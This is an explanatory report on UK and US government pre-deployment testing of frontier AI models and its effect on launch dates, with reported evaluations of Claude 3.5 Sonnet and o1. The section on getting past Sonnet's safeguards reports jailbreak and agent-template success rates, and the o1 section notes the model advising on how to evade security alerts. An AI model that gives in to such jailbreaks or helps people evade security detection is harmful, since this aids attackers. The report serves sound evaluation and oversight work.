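# Government pre-deployment testing of frontier AI models and its effect on launch dates

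## What government pre-deployment testing is, and how it could move a launch

In government pre-deployment testing, a public body examines a new AI model before the developer releases it to the public. The testing covers frontier models, which are general-purpose systems among the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini. The UK AI Security Institute tests models for the British government, and a centre inside the US Commerce Department does so for the American government. Both rely on voluntary agreements with developers. Their testers look mainly for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and for ways around the developer's safeguards.

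Such a test comes shortly before launch, so it could in principle cause a delay, and each extra week may cost the company a week of sales. It is hard to tell whether testing has ever delayed a launch, because companies seldom publish the date they were aiming for.

### From training to launch

Developers make a frontier model in stages. The main one is pretraining, in which the model learns from a vast body of text and other data. Post-training then turns the raw model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. A good guide to what comes next is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which the company released on 24 July 2026. (A system card is the developer's document on a model's abilities, risks and tests, usually published on launch day.)

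During training, Anthropic saves versions of the model, which it calls snapshots (more commonly known as checkpoints), and tests several of them. One variant, called "helpful-only", has no safeguards, so evaluators can see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Anthropic bases its final judgement of risk on the release candidate, the version it intends to ship, and on the trend across earlier snapshots.

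Separate tests are needed for the safeguards, which include the refusals that the model learns in training, filters that block harmful exchanges, and monitoring of use. Before launch, the developer and its contractors try to break these safeguards, which is called red-teaming. For Opus 5, the firm Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours red-teaming and completed one of the harmful tasks Anthropic set, while 10a Labs spent around 16 hours and completed none. Both tested an earlier snapshot than the one customers received. Anthropic defends this on the grounds that its safeguards generally work the same way across snapshots.

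A company's own staff normally use a model before anyone else does. OpenAI also evaluated the alignment of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, before allowing internal use. Alignment is roughly a model's tendency to stay within what its operators want, and the evaluation could block internal use. The system card and the release come after internal use, and the release may go to selected users first and the public later.

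An outside tester can join this sequence at several points. The release candidate is the right version to test, but it exists only late in the sequence. Testing an earlier checkpoint leaves more time, but that checkpoint may differ from the model the public gets. The British institute, UK AISI, received early checkpoints of Opus 5 and ran them on three "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks in which the model has to complete an attack from a given starting point. Opus 5 completed the attack on one of these, a company network, in 8 of 10 attempts. Anthropic printed the institute's findings word for word in the system card.

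How close to launch testers must work also depends on what they are looking for. They can measure dangerous abilities on an early checkpoint with the safeguards off. To find weaknesses in the safeguards, they need something close to the finished product, which will probably leave little time to fix whatever they find.

### The two institutes

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, at the international AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The government said then that the institute's first task would be to set up the means of testing powerful new models before they launched. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In the press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he promised that the institute's work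 "won't change", although the release removed bias and freedom of speech from its list of concerns.

Ministers never gave the UK's AI Safety Institute a veto over model releases. The government's founding paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that it is "not a regulator", will not declare any system safe and will bear no responsibility for release decisions. The AI Safety Institute (2024) repeated these limits three months later, called itself "a secondary check" and added that its feedback to developers carries no warranty of accuracy. It also lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model, and chose among them by estimated risk, using indicators such as the amount of computing power used in training. CEPA, a think tank, reports that the institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, and notes that the institute cannot impose decisions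 on companies or governments.

The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025) read the change as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". By 12 October, when the broadcaster CNA published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026)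 that the two terms mean the same thing in law for now and that the order places no obligations on private parties. The order therefore gave the centre no new power over developers.

The centre's job has stayed much the same. On its page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST still lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That total does not separate pre-release tests from post-release ones. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, and evaluators from other agencies may take part.

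According to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, though Transformer judges it the more influential of the two within its own government. Governments can still affect a launch through powers the testers don't hold. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has used export controls to block two Anthropic models.

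### The access window

The access window is the number of days between a tester's first use of a model and the model's public release. It is the simplest measure of how much opportunity an institute had to test the model, though only part of it is testing time. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute asks for a window long enough to run the evaluations, check the quality of the results and report back to the developer before launch. A developer that intends to act on the report needs more time. The tests alone can take from a few days to several weeks.

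The following schedule is invented. A developer freezes a checkpoint 28 days before its planned launch and shares it with an institute 7 days later, leaving an access window of 21 days. The institute needs either 10 or 20 days to test and report, and the developer then needs 5 days for repairs.

| Invented schedule | 10-day test | 20-day test |
|---|---|---|
| Days from fixed checkpoint to planned launch | 28 | 28 |
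| Days before the institute receives it | 7 | 7 |
| Access window | 21 | 21 |
| Testing and reporting | 10 | 20 |
| Repairs | 5 | 5 |
| Days to spare | 6 | −4 |

The shorter test would finish with almost a week to spare before the launch date. The longer one needs 4 more days than the plan allows. The developer can then ask the institute to stop after 16 days, launch on partial results and finish the testing after release, or delay the launch by 4 days, which extends the access window to 25 days.

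The testers are only partly responsible for the shortfall in the second column. If the developer had shared the checkpoint after 3 days instead of 7, the 20-day test would have fitted exactly. So even when a launch waits for a test, a late handover may be the cause. The calculation also assumes that repairs begin only once testing ends, and that nobody tests the repairs. Starting repairs as findings come in would save days, but a second round of tests would use them up again.

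UK AISI has also considered doing most of the testing on "proxy" models that are available earlier and resemble the one due for release. In the invented schedule, this could move much of the 20 days to before the developer fixes its final checkpoint. The institute acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to define "sufficiently similar" or confirm that results carry over from one model to the other.

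The length of a testing window proves little by itself. If a shortage of computing capacity delays the launch, the testers gain unplanned days. A short window does not mean the test was hurried if the testers had spent the previous month with a near-identical checkpoint.

### What a test can change

A test can have five outcomes as far as the launch is concerned, and they are easy to run together.

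Testing may move the public launch date. This is the most obvious effect, and the one a developer has most reason to avoid, because its competitors' dates don't change.

The developer may instead stage the release. When GPT-6 Astra came out, the news outlet Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that a limited set of organisations would have it first. Two days earlier, OpenAI had said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that advanced cybersecurity work with the model would begin with a small group of testers. OpenAI based those limits on its own evaluations of the model's abilities, so Astra is an example of a staged release but not evidence that an institute can bring one about. Staging can also make it unclear whether a launch was delayed, because a company that gives the model to a few customers on the planned day and to everyone else a fortnight later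 can say that it launched on time.

The developer may repair its safeguards and keep its launch date. UK AISI gives this as an example of the purpose of outside testing, in which testers report a specific attack that works and the developer strengthens the model against it. NIST hopes for the same result, which it calls "voluntary product improvements". Making such repairs is much less demanding for a company than postponing a launch, and under non-binding agreements it is probably the most that testers can usually expect.

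Access to a model may also be withdrawn after launch, as happened in 2026 to Mythos and Fable, the two Anthropic models that the Commerce Department blocked. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model itself only days before it went offline, and that those evaluations had little influence on the decision. A withdrawal doesn't change the launch date, so a count of late launches would not include it.

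A test may also lead to no changes. It may still be worth running, because the government learns what is coming and the public may get a second opinion, as happened with Opus 5. Anthropic concluded from its own tests that the model's cyber abilities fell short of those of Mythos 5, chiefly in turning software flaws into working attacks. UK AISI measured progress through simulated networks and found the two models similar. The findings are compatible because the tests measured different skills, but a reader who saw only Anthropic's would think Opus 5 was the more limited model.

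### Why a moved date is hard to see

Showing that a test moved a launch requires knowing the developer's planned release date, the actual release date, and why they differ. Only the actual date is reliably public.

Even when a company is open about a delay, outsiders may not be able to tell how long it was, as OpenAI's Astra model shows. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model and that it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place. Axios noted in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the release timing was already unclear, so one could say only that the model might now come later. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over the previous several weeks. Outsiders cannot measure the length of the delay because OpenAI had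 never announced a release date.

Identifying the cause of a delay takes as much care as measuring its length. A launch may be delayed because an institute has not finished its tests, because another part of government has asked or ordered the developer to wait, or because the developer has decided that the model is not ready. These cases look the same from outside. In Astra's case, a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release", which points to the company's own decision. Officials were working on a review process for new models that same week, so without that remark, an observer who knew about the process might well have attributed the delay to the government.

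Government testing can delay a launch without changing its scheduled date. A developer that expects a ten-day test can include those ten days in its plan from the start, so the launch comes later than it would have without the test. Observers can also blame testing for delays it didn't cause, because a company whose product is late for ordinary engineering reasons has some incentive to say it was being cautious.

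The institutes do little to fill the gap. UK AISI keeps its methods confidential and publishes only some of its results. Transformer reported that the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, though NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month. The remaining evidence is mostly indirect: a target date that a company let slip or a reporter obtained, the day testers first had the model, and statements by people who knew the plan at the time. These statements are most useful when they give both the original date and the reason it changed.

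## Promises of early access, 2023 to mid-2024

The first promises of early access came before the UK's AI Safety Institute existed. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the heads of three AI companies and persuaded each to let his government use its latest models before release, according to a TIME article carried by Magzter. The access was for a task force of officials, the institute's forerunner. That November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak sought a similar promise from a larger group of companies, this time in public.

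### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

On 2 November 2023 Sunak chaired a session with nine other countries, the European Union and the leading Western AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The UK government published the outcome as *Safety Testing* (2023), which is cautiously worded. The participants "recognised the importance of" governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models. They agreed that external tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". No company committed in the document to hand over any particular model.

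Sunak went further the same day in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), announcing a "landmark agreement" on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' willingness to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. UKTN noted in *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

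Six days later, Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, told MPs that nine companies had agreed to work with governments on testing for the most extreme risks "before they release the next generation of their models" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Launching an untested model would break the agreement he described, but arguably not the looser one the government published.

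Even Clifford's version left most practical questions open. Nobody defined "the next generation", so a company could treat an upgrade to an existing model as exempt. There was also no minimum number of days between delivery and release, so a model handed over the day before launch would still have arrived "before" release.

Clifford said governments should, at a minimum, get the model in whatever form the public will get it, whether through a chatbot or, if the developer plans to publish the whole model, in full. He said testers should also be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) if customers will be able to. He thought many of the companies would say this minimum did not go far enough. He also told the committee that the UK's existing arrangements included "logging-free access", meaning that the testers' questions would not end up in a later version of the model.

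The Bletchley statement says very little about what should happen after a bad test result. It makes developers responsible for reducing risks and fixing weaknesses, and it gives governments no say over a model's launch.

Under the statement, governments were to arrange external evaluation of models "developed within their countries", in collaboration with other governments where appropriate. Most of the companies were American, so Britain's claim to test their models depended largely on the goodwill of the companies and the US government.

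Clifford himself saw why companies' goodwill might not be enough. OpenAI finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and then tested it for six months. He argued that it could take that long because no other significant company had a comparable chat product. He expected the commercial pressure to release the next version early to be "very large", since each month of testing would delay customers' access by a month.

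### The disputes of early 2024

By February 2024 the companies were asking how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault, the Financial Times reported, according to China Daily. People close to the companies also told the newspaper that the law did not oblige the companies to change or delay a product because of the tests, and they urged the institute to work faster. Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* recounts that Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, defended its approach by pointing to what the companies had agreed. He was right about the principle, but the published Bletchley agreement did not address either of the companies' questions.

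In late April, Politico reported that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release, and that three had yet to do so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, named the three in its newsletter as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It pointed to Anthropic's Claude 3, which it called the most powerful language model then available to the public. Only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had given the institute early access.

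Politico's claim fits the other evidence. The institute's February progress report described early testing as under way, according to techUK's *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024), and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told the Commons that the institute was testing "both pre and post deployment", as Parallel Parliament records. Both statements could be true even if only one company had cooperated. The first results the institute published, in May, came from models that were already public, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*.

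The best corroboration came in June, when *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* (Hersey, 2024) reported that the institute was understood to have received only two models since its founding, one from Google DeepMind and the new one from Anthropic. If that is right, the other companies at Bletchley had submitted nothing either, though some of them may have had no frontier model ready.

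The companies' objections were mostly practical. They were asked to fit a test of unknown length into a launch plan, with no agreement on what would follow if it went badly. An American developer could also have wondered why it should give the UK government access first, when the Bletchley statement gave the main role to a developer's own government and the US institute had not yet signed any testing agreements (the first came in August 2024). These are reasonable grounds for wanting clearer terms, but they do less to explain why a company that had publicly backed testing before release would launch a major model without any.

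In May, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote that the lack of access, "if true", would "undermine the delivery of the institute's mission". Their report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, asked the government to list the models it had tested before release and any changes that developers had made or refused to make, and to name any company that had denied access. A refusal, they wrote, would contravene the "reported agreement" at Bletchley. Half a year after the summit, the committee was still relying on reports of what the companies had promised. Computer Weekly asked the technology ministry whether it had tested all the models it had been promised, and got no reply.

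None of these accounts describes a company delaying a launch for the institute's testing. The companies worried that testing might hold up their products, but Claude 3, the only launch the accounts single out, went ahead without it.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a second summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer, although Britain had not invited China to the Bletchley session on testing. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the full text under the same title (2024).

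Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold, the company agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

This was much firmer than anything in the Bletchley statement, and in principle it could stop a launch. But the company sets the thresholds, with outside input, and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them. It can also revise its approach, as long as it explains the change publicly.

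The Seoul text is weaker on government testing than its predecessor. Companies should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", and the possible evaluators include their "home governments", meaning the governments of the countries where they are headquartered. Britain co-hosted the summit but was not the home government of any of the sixteen signatories. Google DeepMind is in London, but its American parent, Google, was the signatory. The UK institute could still take part as an independent evaluator if a company chose to involve it. Another clause requires companies to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders help to assess their models, so a company could apparently comply by explaining that no government does.

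| | Bletchley statement (November 2023) | Seoul commitments (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | The "next generation" of frontier models | Models that match or exceed the most advanced |
| How early | Before and after deployment | Before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| Access for testers | No terms | No terms |
| After a bad result | Developers are responsible for fixes | No deployment if the developer cannot bring the risk below its own threshold |

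The phrase "before and during training" could have helped with the timetable problem. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) argues for telling governments about a model before its training begins. Evaluators who know when training will finish can have their tests ready, whereas a government that first hears of a model when the company announces it can only try to catch up. Such notice would delay a launch little, if at all, but the Seoul text lets each company decide when it is appropriate.

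Compliance was partial. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen signatories, counting Google DeepMind as Google. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, concluded that the largest developers had since weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

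### The memorandum and the test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

On 1 April 2024 Donelan and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding under which the British and American institutes would develop a common approach to testing. The institutes intended to carry out at least one joint test on a "publicly accessible model", according to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), so the memorandum gave neither of them new access to unreleased models. They would also share information, subject to national laws "and contracts". The mention of contracts probably means that a developer could let one institute test its model and still restrict what the other learned.

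The information-sharing clause came into use in June 2024, when Anthropic released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* records that the UK institute tested "a near-final model" before deployment and shared its results with the US institute under the memorandum. Anthropic does not say that the US institute received the model itself.

The addendum omits what the British testers found, when they started and how they used the model. Without a start date, nobody can calculate how long they had access, and "near-final" leaves it unclear how far the tested version differed from the released one. The institute confirmed the test to Hersey and said it would publish some of the results later.

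Anthropic's own policy didn't require a full round of safety tests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the model fell short of the trigger, a fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods). The company tested it anyway and linked the decision to its voluntary commitments, including those made in Seoul the month before.

If the model exceeded any of the limits Anthropic had set in advance for its own tests, a council of Anthropic staff and outside experts would decide whether to test further or strengthen the protections. The model stayed within those limits, and Anthropic classed it at AI Safety Level 2, its label for models that it judges to pose no risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic's results therefore gave it no reason to postpone the launch, and the addendum does not indicate that the British test affected the date.

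Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, inferred in his post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that the institute had received only "maximally shallow access", because Anthropic would otherwise have mentioned better access. He also noted that Anthropic described its methods for getting around the model's refusals as "internal". Testers without such methods can miss dangerous abilities that users, who have far more time, later discover.

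His argument rests on what Anthropic left out, which is weak evidence because the company left out almost everything about the British test. But the addendum gives him some support. Anthropic used those methods to estimate how a helpful-only version, one without trained refusals, would have performed. This suggests that it had no such version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test or to give the institute.

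### What the institute learned from its first tests

After about a year of work, the AI Security Institute wrote a post about what it had learned from early evaluations. Much of the post covers which models and risks to test, and how to design and score the tests. The parts most relevant to a launch are the advice on how long tests should take and shorter passages on what testers need from a developer and what they can prepare on their own.

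First, the institute wants access to both the helpful-only version of the model and the version the public will get, with the ability to switch safeguards on and off and permission to fine-tune. This goes well beyond Clifford's minimum, for a good reason. A tester who can use only the public version may spend days getting around its refusals and still not know whether a low score means the model was unable to answer or refused to.

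The institute also wants regular technical discussions with the people at the company who know the model best, both before and during the test. They can explain which prompts and tools bring out the model's abilities and what safeguards they plan to add. They can also share their own test results, which the institute uses to calibrate its own.

The institute can do much of its work before the model arrives. It designs its tests, has them reviewed and drafts the report, including the kind of claims it expects to make. It compares this procedure to preregistering a scientific study. Only details such as the final prompts have to wait for the model. The institute also tests public models periodically as a baseline for new ones. This preparation doesn't use up the access window, so it should make a delay less likely.

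Both the institute and the developers were concerned about secrecy. The institute gave code names to each main company and each pre-deployment test, and limited information to named groups of staff. In return, it wanted guarantees that developers wouldn't log its questions, since a company that saw them could train its next model to do well on them. But a developer that knows too little about a test has less reason to trust the result and may be unable to fix the problems testers found. The institute had not decided how much of its method to reveal.

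It also had not fully answered the question the companies raised in February 2024 about what happens when a test finds a fault. It aimed to decide in advance which results would count as crossing a danger threshold, but acknowledged that governments and developers still had to agree on what a developer should do in that case. It was also still working out how to tell a company about a weakness when the finding might affect national security.

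## The first US agreements and the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, August to December 2024

When UK AISI tested the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, US AISI had no testing agreement with any developer and received only the British results. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that summer. By the end of the year the two institutes had tested a new model from each company before release and published long reports on both.

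### The August 2024 agreements

US AISI announced the agreements on 29 August 2024 in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company had signed its own memorandum of understanding, which set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The agreements also provided for joint research on how to measure models' abilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. US AISI planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with UK AISI.

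The agreements were more definite than anything in the Bletchley statement, because two named companies had now signed documents with their own government about access to their models. They were still not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). According to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024), California's legislators were due to vote as early as that week on a bill to regulate AI broadly. The companies may have found a voluntary arrangement with a federal institute more attractive, but the timing alone doesn't show why they signed.

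NIST did not publish the text of either memorandum with its announcement, so outsiders can't tell which models count as "major", how many days before launch a company must hand one over, whether US AISI is entitled to a version with the safeguards off, or what it may publish without the company's consent. The announcement describes a plan for US AISI to offer feedback but gives it no say over whether or when a model comes out. The two sides later renegotiated the agreements.

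The promise of access after release may have affected launch dates as much as the promise of access before it, because an institute that can keep testing a model after release has less reason to ask a company to wait. In their first joint report, US AISI and UK AISI wrote that they would follow their pre-deployment tests with longer ones after release, as far as their agreements with the companies allowed.

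### How the institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet

On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which confusingly kept the name of the June model. The company credited both institutes with joint testing before deployment in Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*. The institutes published their technical report on 19 November, along with a summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. (One line of the technical report dates the release to 10 October, but this must be a slip, because the introduction and the model's version number both give 22 October.)

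In the joint testing, each institute ran its own tests, and the two discussed methods and how to interpret the results. Together, the tests covered biology, cyber, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards.

Many of the tests used the model as an agent, able to take actions on a computer. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task and the available tools. The model replied with a command, which the software ran in an isolated virtual environment before sending back the output. This repeated until the model solved the task or ran out of turns.

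Before running the full tests, staff tried the model on a separate set of practice tasks, read through what it had done, and fixed anything in the prompts or the virtual environment that was limiting the model's performance. Then they ran the full set, reviewed the results and wrote up their findings. The practice stage uses part of the access window and produces no publishable results, but testers who skip it may mistake a fault in their own set-up for a limit of the model.

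The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with three models that were already public: the June Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and o1-preview, the predecessor of OpenAI's o1. Such comparisons give some idea of how much a release would add to what people can already do. The institutes had tuned their agents mainly to the two Sonnets to reduce the chance of missing a real increase in dangerous ability. They acknowledged that a small Sonnet lead over an OpenAI model might therefore come from the tuning.

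| Test of the upgraded Sonnet | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US AISI | 32.5% | 35% |
| UK hacking challenges, "technical non-expert" level | UK AISI | 90% | 82% |
| UK hacking challenges, "apprentice" level | UK AISI | 36% | 29% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US AISI | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% | 64% |
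| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% | 35% |

The hacking challenges in the table are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. Both institutes gave the model ten attempts at each challenge and counted one success as a pass.

UK AISI used 47 of these challenges, 32 of them private, which made it less likely that the model had seen the answers in training. Experts graded them by the skill required, and "apprentice" meant someone with one to three years of professional experience. There were only 14 challenges at that level, so the upgraded model's 36% is five challenges and its predecessor's 29% is four. The institutes put this result in their summary, although the difference is only one challenge.

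UK AISI's specialists then worked with the model on some of the challenges it had failed, to find out how much help it needed. On one, the model could not produce a working attack even after they told it which strategy to use and gave it a partly written program. Unlike an automatic score, this kind of probing can show whether a model would be useful to a person who already has some skill.

US AISI took its 40 challenges from Cybench, a public collection of hacking competition problems. The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 and the best reference model solved 14, a difference well within the margin of error. The upgraded model solved no challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

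For software and AI development, US AISI gave the model nine exercises in which it had to improve a machine-learning system. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57%, on a scale where 0% was the starting version's score and 100% was the best human result. The best reference model, the June Sonnet, averaged 48% according to the institutes' summary and 46% according to the detailed results. The institutes did not consider the upgraded model's lead statistically significant. Its largest lead in the table was on UK AISI's general reasoning tasks, which included looking up information and working out whether a business activity was profitable.

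For the biology tests, US AISI used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public test of practical laboratory knowledge that PhD-level experts had also taken. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, the model did slightly better than the experts when it had access to specialist software. It roughly matched them at reading tables, and did much worse at planning cloning experiments, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and interpreting figures.

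None of these tests directly measured knowledge of biological weapons. US AISI also thought that trials with people doing real laboratory work would better show how useful the model's help was. UK AISI assessed the model's biological capabilities too but did not publish its findings, so the public results may leave out the more sensitive part of the work.

### Getting past Sonnet's safeguards

The upgraded Sonnet's abilities were mostly close to those of models people could already use, which was reassuring. The results were less reassuring for its safeguards, which both institutes attacked with jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse.

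US AISI chose requests about cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and other illegal activities from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. An automatic grader scored each answer from 1 (no help) to 5 (exceptionally helpful). Without a jailbreak, 98% of the answers scored 1. With each of four jailbreaks, at least half scored 4 or 5.

UK AISI reused a jailbreak it had developed against the June model. Under that jailbreak, the June model had complied with UK AISI's selection of HarmBench requests 98.7% of the time. The upgraded model complied 77.8% of the time on the first attempt, but when the testers tried each request five times, it complied with 97.8% of them at least once. The jailbreak did not noticeably weaken the model, whose accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 60.6% to 60.1%.

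The model was also vulnerable when it worked as an agent, where a simple template raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%. Another public jailbreak was less effective than it had been against the June model, succeeding on 19% of requests within 20 attempts, compared with 53%. UK AISI still judged overall that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Both US AISI and UK AISI noted that earlier research had found the same of other public models.

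A developer could reasonably postpone a launch over results like these. The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before release, but they do not specify which ones or report any fix that followed. A delay alone would have protected very little, however, because the June Sonnet was already on the market and UK AISI's jailbreak worked even better on it.

For automatic grading, US AISI used an unreleased, helpful-only version of the upgraded Sonnet, because an ordinary model might have refused to grade the worst answers. After the June test, Stein-Perlman had inferred in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that UK AISI had received only shallow access. By the autumn Anthropic was evidently willing to share more, at least with US AISI. But the institute mentions the helpful-only version only as a grader, and does not say when it received the model or whether anyone tested it for dangerous abilities.

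### The test of o1

OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, on 5 December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their technical report on it on 18 December. They tested o1's capabilities in cyber, biology, and software and AI development, but did not test its safeguards. A safeguard test would have had limited value because the version OpenAI supplied lacked some of the protections planned for the public version.

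That version also often made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output, a serious handicap in tests that consist largely of issuing commands. The institutes rewrote their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. They ran the full set of tests, found that some faults remained, went back to the practice tasks and then ran the full set again. The institutes therefore spent part of their access window working around the defects of an early checkpoint.

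The public version was probably better in exactly this respect. OpenAI (2024) reports in its system card that it improved the model's format-following and instruction-following between a near-final checkpoint and the release. OpenAI considered these changes small enough for its earlier risk tests to remain valid, but the institutes warned that a version better adapted to using tools might score higher on many of their tests.

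METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had similar trouble with an earlier checkpoint of o1. With METR's basic set-up, o1 seemed to do worse than a model that was already public. After METR adapted the set-up, o1 did about as well as people given two hours per task. METR still thought that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for reasons such as incorrect tool use. If METR had stopped after its first attempt, it would have reported a much weaker model, which is a good argument for giving testers time to adapt.

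For the joint test, the institutes added the upgraded Sonnet to their reference models.

| Test of o1 | Institute | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US AISI | 45% | 35% |
| UK hacking challenges, "technical non-expert" level | UK AISI | 79% | 90% |
| UK hacking challenges, "apprentice" level | UK AISI | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US AISI | 48% | 49% |
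| Software engineering | UK AISI | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 57% | 58% |

(The technical report also gives o1's apprentice score as 46% in one place. The detailed results and the institutes' summary both have 36%.)

Only the first row shows o1 clearly ahead. The model solved every Cybench challenge that any of the other models had solved, and three cryptography challenges that none of them had. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with US AISI's cyber evaluation by reading transcripts of the model's attempts and giving their views on how realistic the challenges were. An institute inside the government could get this help more easily than a company could.

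On the professional-level challenges in OpenAI's own hacking tests, o1 did worse than o1-preview, with success rates of 13% and 16%. US AISI found the opposite, with o1 at 45% and o1-preview at 35%. Both results may be right, because the two sets of challenges were different and OpenAI had left out those that a model could solve by copying textbook examples. OpenAI rated o1's cyber risk as low, and the institutes did not dispute that rating, but a reader with only OpenAI's numbers would have thought that o1 was no better at hacking than o1-preview.

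In biology, US AISI used the same five sets of LAB-Bench questions, with help from experts at the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security. The model came close to the human experts on the sequence questions when it had specialist software. It matched them on the cloning questions when US AISI asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer.

US AISI also checked whether the multiple-choice format made the questions too easy. It rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to produce its own answer, and scores generally fell for both o1 and the other models. But many of o1's wrong answers were off by only one, such as 380 where the correct length was 379. As with Sonnet, UK AISI did not publish its biology findings.

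In one case, UK AISI judged o1 by its earlier findings on o1-preview. It had found that o1-preview could warn a user when a hacking technique might trigger a security alert and advise on how to avoid the alert, and it concluded that o1 probably could too. The institute has considered using this kind of proxy testing more widely.

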